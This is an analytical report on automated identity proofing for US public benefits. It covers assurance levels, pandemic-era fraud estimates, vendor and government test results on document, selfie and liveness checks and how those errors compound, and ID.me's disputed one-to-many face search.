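# Automated identity verification for public benefits: failures and lessons

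## How identity checks came to stand in front of public benefits

Identity proofing, or identity verification, means establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. Since 2020, American agencies have required it for online access to many public services, including unemployment insurance, tax accounts and Social Security. Applicants typically photograph a driver's licence and then their own face, and software does the first check of whether the two match.

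An agency that pays benefits has to check both that applicants are who they claim to be and that they qualify. Whether someone qualifies depends on facts other than identity, which for unemployment insurance are mainly past wages, the reason the job ended and the search for new work. A laid-off worker can therefore qualify for benefits but fail the identity check because their phone is too old to take a usable photograph.

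*Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), separates people who pretend to be someone else from people who apply for benefits they don't qualify for. Identity proofing addresses only the first kind of fraud. A man who draws unemployment benefits under his own name while working for cash will pass any identity check, because he is who he claims to be. Political arguments about benefit fraud often conflate the two kinds.

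### One applicant's way through the checks

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for unemployment insurance on her state's website. The steps are much the same across states, though the order varies and some states leave a few out.

An applicant types in her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. A credential provider, the organisation that verifies people and issues them a login, compares these details with official records, such as a state's driver licensing files, to determine which person with that name she claims to be. She photographs both sides of her licence, and software looks for alterations and checks that the numbers follow the right format. These checks establish that the identity is real and the document plausible, but a thief holding her licence could pass them too. So the provider asks for a selfie, compares it with the licence photo, and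 sends her phone a code to type back. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) calls these stages resolution (determining which person the applicant claims to be), validation (checking that the evidence is genuine) and verification (checking that the applicant is that person).

One-to-one matching compares an applicant's selfie with the photo on their own document to check whether the two match. Some providers have also used one-to-many matching, which compares a face with every face in a database to find duplicates or known fraudsters. An honest applicant can then come under suspicion for resembling a stranger, and a chance resemblance becomes more likely as the database grows.

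Fraud screening is a separate process, and the applicant may never learn that it took place. Software combines signals about the claim, such as a bank account that also appears on several other claims, to estimate how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. This estimate, called a fraud score, can be a number or a flag. Many of the signals come from shared data. According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2022), states can send their claims to the Integrity Data Hub, a central system that compares them with various datasets to look for possible signs of fraud or identity theft.

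If the automated check fails, the worker needs another way to prove her identity. She might have a video call with a trusted referee, a trained person who verifies applicants when the software can't, or show her documents in person. Some people leave the process before it gives any result, which is known as abandonment. For those who get through, the agency then decides whether their wages and the way they lost the job entitle them to payment.

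An identity check makes a false rejection when it turns away a genuine person and a false acceptance when it lets an impostor through. A false alarm occurs when fraud screening flags a legitimate claim as suspect, which has happened on a large scale in both California and Michigan. False rejections and false acceptances trade off against each other. A provider that requires a closer match between selfie and licence will admit fewer impostors but turn away more genuine applicants, and relaxing the requirement has the opposite effect. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose the balance between them.

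The errors also affect different people. A false acceptance costs the government money and often harms the person whose name the impostor used. A false rejection harms an applicant who may have no wages. Auditors can estimate stolen payments years later by sampling paid claims, but a genuine applicant who gives up halfway leaves no paid claim to sample, so the harm from false rejections is much harder to count.

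### Assurance levels and the organisations that run the checks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, defines three identity assurance levels (IALs) for how rigorously an applicant's identity is checked, which it last revised in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, IAL1 requires one piece of evidence, which the provider must check, and leaves face matching optional. IAL2 requires more or stronger evidence and a firmer link between that evidence and the applicant, with or without automated face comparison. According to GAO's summary of the 2017 edition, IAL3 requires the applicant's physical presence and a trained representative of the provider.

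The edition matters when reading older documents, because the 2017 edition required no evidence for IAL1, and an agency that used that level took the applicant's word. Most agencies ask for IAL2. *Process of identity proofing*, a guide from U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that lends technologists to governments, treats IAL2 as the generally appropriate level for unemployment agencies.

Few agencies run identity checks themselves. According to Digital Government Hub, an online library of research on public services, the private company ID.me verifies identities for many of them. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched Login.gov, the federal government's shared login and identity service, in 2017, and over 100 million users had joined by late 2024. Thomson Reuters, an information company, sells governments software that screens benefit claims for signs of fraud.

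### The pandemic and the money lost

Most of these parts existed before 2020, but the pandemic made them a standard feature of claiming benefits. In spring 2020, Covid shutdowns put millions of people out of work within weeks, and state unemployment offices, many of them running decades-old computer systems, faced more claims than they had ever handled. Congress added four emergency programmes to regular unemployment insurance. GAO found that the demand and the need to respond quickly further raised the risk of fraud in a system that already had trouble controlling it.

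Agencies let many applicants certify their own circumstances because checking takes time and people with no income could not wait. But self-certification removed a little-noticed safeguard. In regular unemployment insurance, a former employer hears about the claim and can object that the supposed claimant still works there. The emergency aid also covered self-employed people, who have no employer to object. A thief with a stolen name and Social Security number needed only to falsely claim to have lost work, and nobody would check the claim before the first payment.

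The U.S. Department of Labor attributed the surge in fraudulent filings to sophisticated criminal rings using stolen identities or "synthetic" ones, which mix real and fake information (*US Department of Labor issues guidance to states on identity verification*). It sent the guidance, *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance (UI) Claims* (2021), to the states in April 2021, a year after the emergency payments began.

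GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives the best-known estimate of the fraud, between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, put the total paid out at about $900 billion. GAO sampled payments, matched them against other federal databases and extrapolated statistically, and it conceded that nobody will ever know the full extent with certainty. The Labor Department objected that the method probably overstated the loss, but GAO stood by it. The House Ways and Means Committee, whose Republican chairman had asked for the study, cited outside experts who believed the figure was $400 billion.

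By May 2023, states had reported finding only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments case by case and recovering $1.2 billion. GAO's low estimate is about nineteen times the amount they had found, though some of that gap may reflect the uncertainty the Labor Department complained about. Even so, states had recovered only about one cent for each dollar in GAO's low estimate, and this low recovery rate is the strongest argument for checking people before paying them.

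GAO's range covers unemployment fraud of every kind, including claims by real people who lied about their work. Identity checks could therefore have prevented only part of the estimated losses.

Congress appropriated $2 billion in March 2021 for purposes that included detecting and preventing unemployment fraud, but took back $1 billion of the unspent money in 2023. By July 2023 the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion in grants to states, which spent some of it on verification software. That month the department also began offering states identity checks through Login.gov, and it later agreed to pay for each transaction. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity* (2026) upgraded the offer to Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2), with a selfie or a visit to a post office. By then 22 states were using the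 earlier service, and the department gave another 25 states and territories until 30 September 2026 to join. It also reminded every state to keep a non-digital route for claimants.

### Executive Order 14395

On 16 March 2026 President Trump widened the effort from unemployment insurance to federal benefits in general. *Establishing the Task Force To Eliminate Fraud* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14395, set up a task force under the Vice President. Agencies had 30 days to list the transactions most open to fraud, such as new enrolments and changes of payment account. Within 60 days the task force was to coordinate the adoption, "as appropriate", of minimum anti-fraud requirements, which "may include" screening, proof of identity and eligibility verification. Within 90 days each member had to submit a plan for carrying them out. The task force was also to recommend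 ways of withholding federal funds from states whose controls fall short. The order leaves each agency to decide how strict any identity check should be.

Trump's stated reason is that states hand out federal money without checking who receives it. He wrote that some let applicants certify their own eligibility and refuse to share enrolment data that would allow federal verification. He accused the previous administration of weakening oversight and alleged, without giving figures, that certain officials steer welfare to migrants to build political support. The order's main example is Minnesota, where the non-profit Feeding Our Future stole nearly $250 million by opening fake meal sites and billing for meals it never served.

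Courts have convicted nearly 50 people over that fraud. Organisations that billed the government committed it, so no selfie check on families claiming benefits would have caught it. Most of the order concerns eligibility, providers and data sharing, where identity proofing does little to help.

The non-partisan Congressional Research Service gave the order a mixed assessment in *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026). It agreed that self-attestation had contributed directly to the pandemic losses and thought that stronger checks before payment might reduce future ones. But it doubted that the task force could improve data sharing without new legislation, noted that states may lack the money to upgrade their systems, and expected legal challenges if agencies withheld funds that Congress had already appropriated. Like the administration, GAO opposes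 self-attestation, and in September 2026 it urged Congress to end its use for both identity and eligibility.

Critics objected more to the purpose of the checks than to the checks themselves. Route Fifty's *Trump's anti-fraud task force poised to scrutinize benefits programs* (2026) quotes Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, who noted that the order names Democratic-run states and called the campaign "effectively a war on blue state safety nets". Trump had also fired nearly 20 inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud inside agencies. Jordan Burris of Socure, which sells identity verification and stands to gain, called the effort "long overdue" but worried that politics would crowd out any change to the underlying system.

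In June 2026 the acting labour secretary, Sonderling (2026), warned governors that he was ready to withhold administrative funding, and his department listed weak identity verification among the causes of fraud (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor demands immediate action from governors*). His main evidence was that six states had made more than $2.4 billion in improper payments in a year. Improper payments are payments made in error, whatever the cause, and fraud accounted for less than a tenth of the overpayments that states identified during the pandemic. The California governor's office blamed lax rules and rushed payments under the first Trump administration, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud -- or face penalties*, 2026). In October the administration sent Congress a bill with mandatory minimum sentences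 for benefit fraud (Talcott, *Trump administration presses Congress for anti-fraud legislation*, 2026).

Some governors replied that the federal government had cut the money for the controls it was demanding. In the State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Slams Trump Administration for Using Misleading Data* (2026), Governor Tony Evers protested that the Labor Department had terminated $29 million meant to modernise his state's unemployment system, part of $675 million in grants it had cancelled across more than 30 states and territories. The department said at the time that the Wisconsin grant did not "effectuate agency priorities".

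## How remote identity proofing works and where it rejects genuine people

Most remote identity proofing products run the same few checks in sequence, and a genuine applicant has to pass all of them. GAO described one such sequence in detail in its 2024 review of Login.gov, whose standard process did not yet include a selfie.

### Matching typed details against records

According to GAO, Login.gov sends the details an applicant types in to LexisNexis, a data company, which checks whether they all belong to one person. LexisNexis returns a code for each item, such as one for a matching date of birth or one for a Social Security number that does not go with the name. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators runs another service that compares the licence data with the issuing state's files. This step produces a list of matches and mismatches between databases, before anyone has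 looked at the applicant.

Honest applicants can fail this check because the databases behind it are out of date. *Common Identity Verification Failures*, Login.gov's help page for agencies, lists a recent change of name, address or phone number as one reason for failure. The databases take from a day to several months to update, and only after the person has told banks, insurers, phone companies and government offices about the change. Login.gov can confirm the new details once enough of those sources have them, and it cannot override its vendors in the meantime. A woman who marries, takes a new surname and moves house might have a valid licence and still fail for weeks.

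People with few records can also be hard to verify. The checks draw on sources such as credit cards, bank accounts, utility bills and phone contracts, so a school leaver, a recent immigrant or someone who lives mostly on cash may have what lenders call a thin credit file, with too little recorded history to confirm much. Many people who need benefits are probably in this position.

Login.gov sends a one-time code to an applicant's phone only after LexisNexis checks that the number belongs to the applicant and that the applicant is the account owner, meaning the person who gets the bill. People who are on a parent's or spouse's plan, or who have a prepaid phone, may fail the ownership check even though they could easily enter the code.

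Applicants can also get stuck before or after this step. The Small Business Administration told GAO that 30 to 40 per cent of its users failed while creating a Login.gov account, before they had to prove their identity, and that the choice of login methods could confuse them. Later, an applicant whose details all match may still set off a fraud signal. Login.gov then gives the user an error code and a phone number, and asks the user to call again at every sign-in until its fraud team has settled the case.

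### Reading and authenticating the document

LexisNexis also checks the licence photographs for Login.gov. Its software looks for alterations and checks that the card matches the template for its type and that the printed text matches the barcode data. If it finds no problems, it returns a pass.

A real card can fail any of these comparisons because of a worn barcode, a scratched surface, glare from a ceiling lamp or a blurred picture from an old phone. Login.gov also does not accept expired licences. Arun Vemury, who directs the biometric and identity technology centre at the Department of Homeland Security, pointed out in Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) that states do not necessarily design the security features on licences for checks over the internet. A photograph does not capture many of the features that a clerk would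 check by touching the card or tilting it towards the light.

Vemury's department has run the most useful public tests of these products, at a facility in Maryland. It held the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration in 2023 and 2024 and began the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025. The demonstration tested 12 document checkers on 1,000 real state ID cards and 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that performance depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture. The department advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10 per cent, and NIST has since included that advice in its guidelines. The department did not publish the detailed results, because the error rates were so high that publishing them might have helped forgers.

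The rally tested seven document-checking products, and its public results are poor. The test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) by Microblink, one of the vendors. Four of the seven products rejected too many genuine cards to meet the department's minimum, and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97 per cent of the genuine cards and accepted more than 10 per cent of the fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine card.

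The two best products made different trade-offs between rejecting genuine cards and accepting fakes. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's software rejected 0.6 per cent of genuine cards but accepted 13.8 per cent of fakes, while Microblink's rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine cards and accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes. No product in the test was best on both measures. An agency worried about rejecting genuine claimants would lean towards Incode, and one worried about theft towards Microblink.

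Pass rates from everyday use look better but are hard to interpret. Intellicheck, another vendor, analysed nearly 100 million checks from 2025 and reported that 97.85 per cent of IDs passed, with much higher failure rates in some industries (Help Net Security's *Identity verification systems are struggling with synthetic fraud*). The checks ranged from alcohol purchases to credit card applications. The failures include both expired cards and suspected fakes, and the pass rate does not measure how many of the rejected cards were real.

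### Comparing the selfie with the document photo

Face-matching software finds the face in each picture, turns it into a string of numbers and scores how alike the two strings are. The provider chooses a threshold, and any score below it counts as a mismatch.

Testers describe the errors with two rates, which Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* defines. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above it. Because one threshold produces both, raising it pushes the false match rate towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one, as NIST (2019) sets out in its study of face recognition and demographics. Invented figures show how the exchange might run for a single product:

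| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | Impostor pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 70 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 5% | 0.01% |

If 100 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 turns away about 80 more genuine people and stops roughly one more impostor. If 5,000 are impostors, the same change turns away 40 more genuine people and stops 45 more impostors. The right threshold therefore depends on how many applicants are impostors. That number jumped in 2020 and has presumably changed since, so a threshold chosen in an emergency may be far too strict for an ordinary year.

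Face software has become much better at matching ID photos to selfies. *DocFace* (2018) found that existing programs that did well on ordinary photographs lost much of their accuracy on this task. The follow-up paper, *DocFace+* (2018), attributed this partly to the low quality of document photos. People are not very good at it either. The same paper cites a study in which trained passport officers in Sydney accepted the wrong person 14 per cent of the time.

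Homeland Security's demonstration tested 16 products with 1,633 volunteers, who took selfies on three recent smartphones. The products compared these selfies with photos of the volunteers' IDs. The median product failed to match only about 0.2 per cent of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, but two products failed on more than 90 per cent. The most common error, accounting for 55 per cent of the total, was failing to find a usable face on the ID before any comparison. Many products struggled with this when the picture was rotated.

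Thresholds were hard to set in advance. The department asked for a false match rate of one in 10,000. Of 14 products, four let random impostors through at three or more times that rate, and five others were about three times stricter than intended. An agency may therefore not get the balance between the two errors that it specified. Real thieves also differ from random impostors, because a thief with a choice of stolen identities can pick one of the same sex, race and approximate age. False matches rose about tenfold for such pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the researchers, suggested aiming for a rate ten times lower to compensate, but by the logic of the table above, that would lead to more rejections of genuine applicants.

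The 2025 rally, which used 1,632 volunteers and the same three phone models, found a similar spread. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 products met the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, while three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that Paravision's software made 26 false matches in nearly eight million impostor comparisons. The company reported that the software missed fewer than 0.08 per cent of genuine pairs.

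The evidence on how face matching performs across demographic groups is mixed and easy to misread. NIST's 2019 study found that most algorithms performed differently across groups (NIST). The Security Industry Association, a trade group, stressed in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that false match rates were still mostly tiny. Rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, but only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any group in a set of American police photographs.

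NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then gives the lowest and highest false match rates across five world regions, five age groups and two sexes. A high rate for older women, for example, would mean that a thief could more easily pass as an older woman, but it would not show how often the software rejects older women themselves. The best algorithms falsely reject so few people that there is little room for a gap between groups. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* reports that in NIST's June 2023 test the company's software missed under 0.65 per cent of genuine pairs in every group. In Homeland Security's demonstration, the median product missed no more than 0.35 per cent in any group for selfies taken under controlled conditions, and the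 rate was highest for Black volunteers.

### Checking that a live person is present

A thief could hold a photograph of the victim up to the camera, so providers add a liveness check, which engineers call presentation attack detection. Passive checks analyse the selfie the applicant has already taken, while active checks require an action in real time, such as blinking or turning the head. Both classify the face as either live or a picture, screen or mask.

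Active checks caused genuine people much more trouble than passive checks in the demonstration, where 660 volunteers tried six active and 15 passive products. The median active product accepted 85 per cent of genuine users and the worst accepted 41 per cent. The median passive product made no errors on genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62 per cent. Active checks failed 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over, probably because older people had more difficulty with instructions on a small screen. GSA has also acknowledged that people with visual, mobility and cognitive impairments face barriers when they apply for government programmes online (Biometric Update's *GSA finds bias in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*).

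Passive checks are sensitive to lighting. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial products on 634 paid volunteers, using an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The vendors had set their products to reject 1 per cent of genuine people. The researchers took photographs with staff helping, first under office lighting and then in near darkness. In a final self-service session, an app took the picture automatically. They counted a product as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of genuine people on the phone where it performed worst.

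Seven of the nine products met that standard in office light, four in the self-service session and one in low light. Across products and phones, the average rejection rate was 4 per cent in office light, 8 per cent in self-service and 14 per cent in low light. A few products with very high rejection rates pulled these averages up, and the medians were 0, 2 and 4 per cent. One product that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66 per cent of people in low light on the iPhone but 4 per cent on the Samsung.

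Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of conditions from that of product and phone. Low light multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. A typical product with a 1.4 per cent error rate in office light would have a rate of 5.4 per cent in low light and 2.8 per cent in the self-service session. That session also used warmer, more frontal lighting, so some of the effect attributed to automatic capture may come from the lamps. Because the three phones were all fairly recent, the experiment probably understates how often an applicant with an old phone in a dim flat would be rejected.

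### How small losses add up

None of these error rates sounds disastrous for a decent product. But the applicant has to pass every check, and the pass rates multiply. Take an illustrative chain in which the document check passes 95 per cent of genuine people, the face match 93 per cent of those who reach it, and the liveness check 96 per cent of the rest:

0.95 × 0.93 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85

Of 1,000 genuine applicants, about 850 get through. Adding a records check that passes 95 per cent would cut that to about 806. For 95 per cent of genuine people to pass all four checks, each check would have to pass about 98.7 per cent.

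Multiplying the pass rates assumes that each percentage applies to the people who reach that stage. Laboratory tests usually try each check on everybody, and the same people may fail several of them, because a bad phone camera spoils both the licence photo and the selfie. If the failures in the example overlapped completely, the chain would pass 93 per cent, the same as the check with the lowest pass rate. If they never overlapped, it would pass 84 per cent. If half of the 150 rejected applicants succeeded on another try, the pass rate would rise to about 92 per cent. A retry can fix a blurred photograph but not a surname that is out of date in the databases, and it also gives impostors another attempt.

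Homeland Security's results suggest that the illustration, if anything, overstates how often genuine people pass. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that there were more than 3,000 ways to combine the tested products for checking documents, matching faces and detecting liveness. Only 5 per cent of these combinations let genuine people through at least 90 per cent of the time, and this doesn't count anyone rejected by checks against credit, phone or government records.

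Vemury said companies often don't know their false rejection rates and rely on customers to report how much fraud gets through and how many real people get stuck. In the data, a genuine applicant who was rejected looks much like a thief who was stopped, and people tend to assume the technology was right. Measuring how often it was wrong requires an experiment with people whose identities the researchers already know.

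### The GSA and Clarkson University study

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested whole products in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. The researchers came mainly from Clarkson University and GSA. GSA runs Login.gov and wanted to know whether remote proofing put some groups at a disadvantage.

GSA recruited participants for its equity study across the United States and its territories from August 2023 to April 2024, through colleges, non-profits, survey panels and social media. It aimed for about 4,000 people, to represent five racial and ethnic groups equally and distinguish real differences from random error (GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*). The 3,991 who finished each filled in a survey on age, gender, race and skin tone, then used their own phone to photograph an ID card and take a selfie for each of five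 commercial products, in random order. The study platform hid the brands as far as possible and never told participants whether they had passed. Researchers reviewed each transaction by hand to keep fraudulent ones out of the results. They also added known fakes so that a vendor could not do well by accepting everyone, and left the fakes out of the results.

The paper gives the products animal names and does not identify which company made each one, though a 2023 GSA privacy assessment listed TransUnion, Socure and Jumio among the vendors (Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024)).

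| Product | Genuine people rejected | Error margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

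Four of the five products rejected between 10 and 16 per cent of genuine people, close to the rate in the illustrative chain. The fifth rejected more than half.

The error margin needs some explaining, because the study's verdicts on fairness depend on it. Anyone who compares 13 groups (five by race, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone) will find some that differ from the average by luck alone. To estimate how far luck could reach, Fatima and colleagues used a bootstrap, a technique that reuses the sample to imitate fresh ones. For each product they:

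1. drew a new sample of the same size from the participants at random, so that some people appeared twice or more and others not at all;
2. recalculated the rejection rate of every group;
3. recorded the largest gap between any group's new rate and its original one;
4. repeated this 1,000 times and took a value near the top of the recorded gaps as the margin.

The study classified a product as inequitable if any group's rejection rate differed from the product's average by more than the margin. Using the largest gap each time reduces the risk of wrongly classifying a product as inequitable, because it allows for chance variation in whichever of the 13 groups is furthest from the average.

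The test is weak at detecting unfairness. Rejection rates for small groups vary widely in the resampling, which widens the margin for every group. Only 576 participants were in the darkest skin group. Under Badger's margin, a group could be rejected 22 per cent of the time, against an average of 14.3 per cent, and the product would still count as equitable. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all came close to the upper limit for the darkest skin group without crossing it. "Equitable" in this paper therefore means that the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of any differences, and a larger sample might well have found other products besides Dingo inequitable. The two findings against Dingo also overlap, because many of the Black participants will have been in the darkest skin group.

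The study measured only the rejection of genuine people, so its results cannot show whether Hedgehog was strict or faulty, or whether Marmot, which rejected fewer genuine people, also let in more impostors. It also did not separate rejections by cause. Dingo's higher rejection rate for Black participants might come from the face match, the liveness check, or the way the phone exposed darker skin in the selfie, and each would need a different fix.

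Some limits of the study by Fatima and colleagues suggest that the true error rates are worse. They excluded everyone who gave up partway through, and they acknowledge that those people were probably less comfortable with the technology. Volunteers recruited partly online may also be better with phones than the average claimant. On the other hand, participants who never learned they had been rejected couldn't try again in better light, as real applicants often can. Fatima and colleagues defend a 10 per cent error rate by arguing that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since visiting an office is less convenient and checking only typed details is more open to fraud.

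A GSA spokesperson said in 2024 that a final, peer-reviewed report analyzing every step would follow in 2025. That analysis would answer the most important open question, but the report has been slow to appear. The copy of Fatima and colleagues' paper in the National Science Foundation's public repository has the same text as the September 2024 preprint. SAIC (2026), the contractor whose laboratory works on Homeland Security's tests, was still citing the preprint in April 2026.

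### Why the algorithm scores better than the product

Marmot rejected 10.5 per cent of genuine people, while the median face matcher in Homeland Security's demonstration missed 0.2 per cent of genuine pairs. The comparison is rough because the people, phones and products differ, but a gap of about fiftyfold still needs an explanation.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the tests leave out. NIST gives an algorithm a fixed collection of photographs and measures only how well it compares them. Nobody has to find a licence, hold a phone steady, read instructions or wait for a page to load. Homeland Security tested each step with live volunteers, but on three recent phones and partly with staff to help. The GSA participants were at home, using their own phones and lighting, and a failure anywhere in the process counted against the product. Three of the five products used face algorithms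 that NIST had tested, so a respectable NIST score did not prevent a double-digit rejection rate.

Hanna Kim, then director of Login.gov, made a similar distinction in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's identity service on track to meet key standards, program director says*. Asked about bias, she said that the study's error rate covered the entire process and did not isolate face matching. She added that Login.gov had deliberately picked a vendor with good NIST results. Those results are a sensible basis for choosing a face matcher, but they don't test the document photo, the liveness check or the phone record. In the chain above, a perfect face matcher would raise the overall pass rate only from 85 to 91 per cent.

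Tests of whole products are rare partly because they are hard to run. According to SAIC, developers must not have seen the test images beforehand, privacy rules limit who can hold real IDs, and large trials are expensive. Testing is even harder when a product combines parts from several companies, especially if testers measure security separately from ease of use. Agencies therefore mostly choose products based on evidence about the individual parts.

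### AI-made documents and faces

Generative AI has made it cheaper to produce a convincing picture of a licence or a face, and the industry treats this as a serious threat. The FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online login, asked 2,000 consumers in Britain and America about deepfakes, among other concerns (FIDO Alliance's *How can we verify users are genuine in an online world?*). Public fear of these fakes is better documented than the ability of identity checks to detect them.

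For documents, the nearest measurement is the rally, where Homeland Security investigators supplied the forgeries. The best product accepted under 1 per cent of them, but five of seven failed to meet the department's minimum standard. The reported figures do not separate AI-made forgeries from others. A 2025 academic competition also found that spoofed ID cards remain difficult to detect. Results for faces are better. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack in the demonstration, and the median product missed only 2 per cent of printed photos and screens, although one missed 88 per cent. In the rally, Identy's active check let no attack through and rejected 6 per cent of genuine users. Those tests mostly used objects shown to a camera, and the same products may perform differently on computer-generated faces. NIST has published reports on passive liveness software and on detecting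 morphs, single images that blend two people's faces.

Documents matter more here because the later checks depend on them. The selfie comparison establishes only that the applicant resembles the photo on the card. If the card is a good forgery, a match proves very little, and the typed details will agree with the records if the thief stole them from a real person. A provider could tighten the document check, but more people with worn or badly lit cards would then fail. Or it could compare the applicant with the issuing state's records, which Fatima and colleagues recommend where states offer the service. That depends less on the condition of the card and more on whether the state has an up-to-date record of the person.

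## ID.me: face recognition, video queues and disputed claims

During the pandemic, unemployed people in about half the states went through these checks with one company, ID.me. It began in 2010 as an online marketplace for military veterans. By July 2021 it had gone from vetting unemployment claimants in no states to 27 within a year, according to Reuters' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost*. Reuters reviewed records from 11 agencies and found that many states had used emergency or sole-source exemptions to skip competitive bidding.

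ID.me already had most of the service running. ID.me (2022) told Congress that since 2019 it had offered video interviews to veterans who lived abroad or had no credit record. Its unemployment work began in Florida, where officials had a backlog of claims that the state's software had marked as suspect. In July 2020 the state invited about 52,000 of these claimants to verify through ID.me. About 26 per cent tried, and 86 per cent of those succeeded. Georgia then invited roughly 78,000 people, of whom some 19,000 tried and more than 14,000 succeeded.

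ID.me presented both pilots as successes, and they were for about 25,000 genuine claimants stuck in a backlog. But only about a fifth of the people invited in each state were verified. Many of the rest were probably thieves unwilling to show their faces. Others may have missed the message, found work or had no smartphone, and the results don't show how many people were in each group.

By the end of February 2022, ID.me had verified nearly 10 million people for state and local unemployment agencies. Agencies paid it only when a user verified successfully or logged in.

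### The one-to-many search

A selfie check that compares an applicant only with the photo on a licence will not catch an organised thief who prints his own photo on twenty forged licences, because his face will match all twenty. In February 2021 ID.me added a one-to-many search, called Duplicate Face Detection, to catch such people.

When a new applicant took a selfie, Amazon's Rekognition software compared it with the selfies of people ID.me had already verified. A match under a different name suggested that one person was claiming two identities. A human then reviewed the case, and applicants who seemed unlikely to be fraudsters could continue another way, such as through a video interview. In a letter to Congress, ID.me (2022) reported that the search flagged about 8 in 10,000 users and did not use outside databases.

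ID.me told its government customers about the search but denied it in public. CyberScoop's *ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn’t use powerful facial recognition tech* revealed the contradiction in January 2022, and CyberScoop later established that ID.me had told states as early as November 2020 that it was considering one-to-many matching. ID.me also described the search to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from March 2021. Yet in talking points it gave states that summer, when the search had been running for about five months, ID.me compared one-to-many recognition to picking a single face out of the crowd at a U2 concert. It called the practice "highly problematic" and added, "ID.me does not do that."

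ID.me repeated the denial in a press release on 24 January 2022 (ID.me, 2022). In it, chief executive Blake Hall compared the company's face matching to unlocking a phone with a selfie. The next day an engineer warned colleagues in an internal message that "we can't keep doing one thing and saying another". On 26 January Hall admitted to the search on LinkedIn. He also apologised, telling Axios that he never intended to mislead (*ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition*, 2022).

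Hall's explanation was that describing anti-fraud methods helps criminals get round them. That could justify not mentioning the search, but not denying it. ID.me's lawyers later distinguished verifying identity, which used only one-to-one matching, from preventing fraud, which used the search. An applicant could hardly have guessed that distinction from the sentence "ID.me does not use 1:many facial recognition". Even IRS officials, who knew about the search, had asked the company why its public statements emphasised one-to-one matching.

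### Why the disclosure mattered

ID.me added applicants' selfies to a database that it searched whenever somebody new enrolled, though applicants had reason to think the company would compare their selfies only with their own licences. Four Democratic senators called these searches an endless digital "line up" of innocent people when they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate in May 2022 (Krebs on Security, 2022). At the time, ID.me kept selfies for seven and a half years after a user closed the account, and it could share biometric data with an agency in cases of apparent fraud. Some applicants might well have agreed to this in return for protection against identity theft, but ID.me never gave them the choice, and many needed the money too badly to refuse.

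The demographic differences that NIST found in false match rates matter more in such a search, because a false match puts an honest person under suspicion. If software confuses East African women with one another more often, the search will wrongly flag more of them as fraudsters. The senators raised this risk, though they had only general results for many algorithms and no figure for the software ID.me used.

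A short calculation shows how fast the risk grows with the database. Suppose that two strangers' selfies match by chance with probability *f*. An honest applicant compared with *N* strangers then has this probability of at least one false match:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

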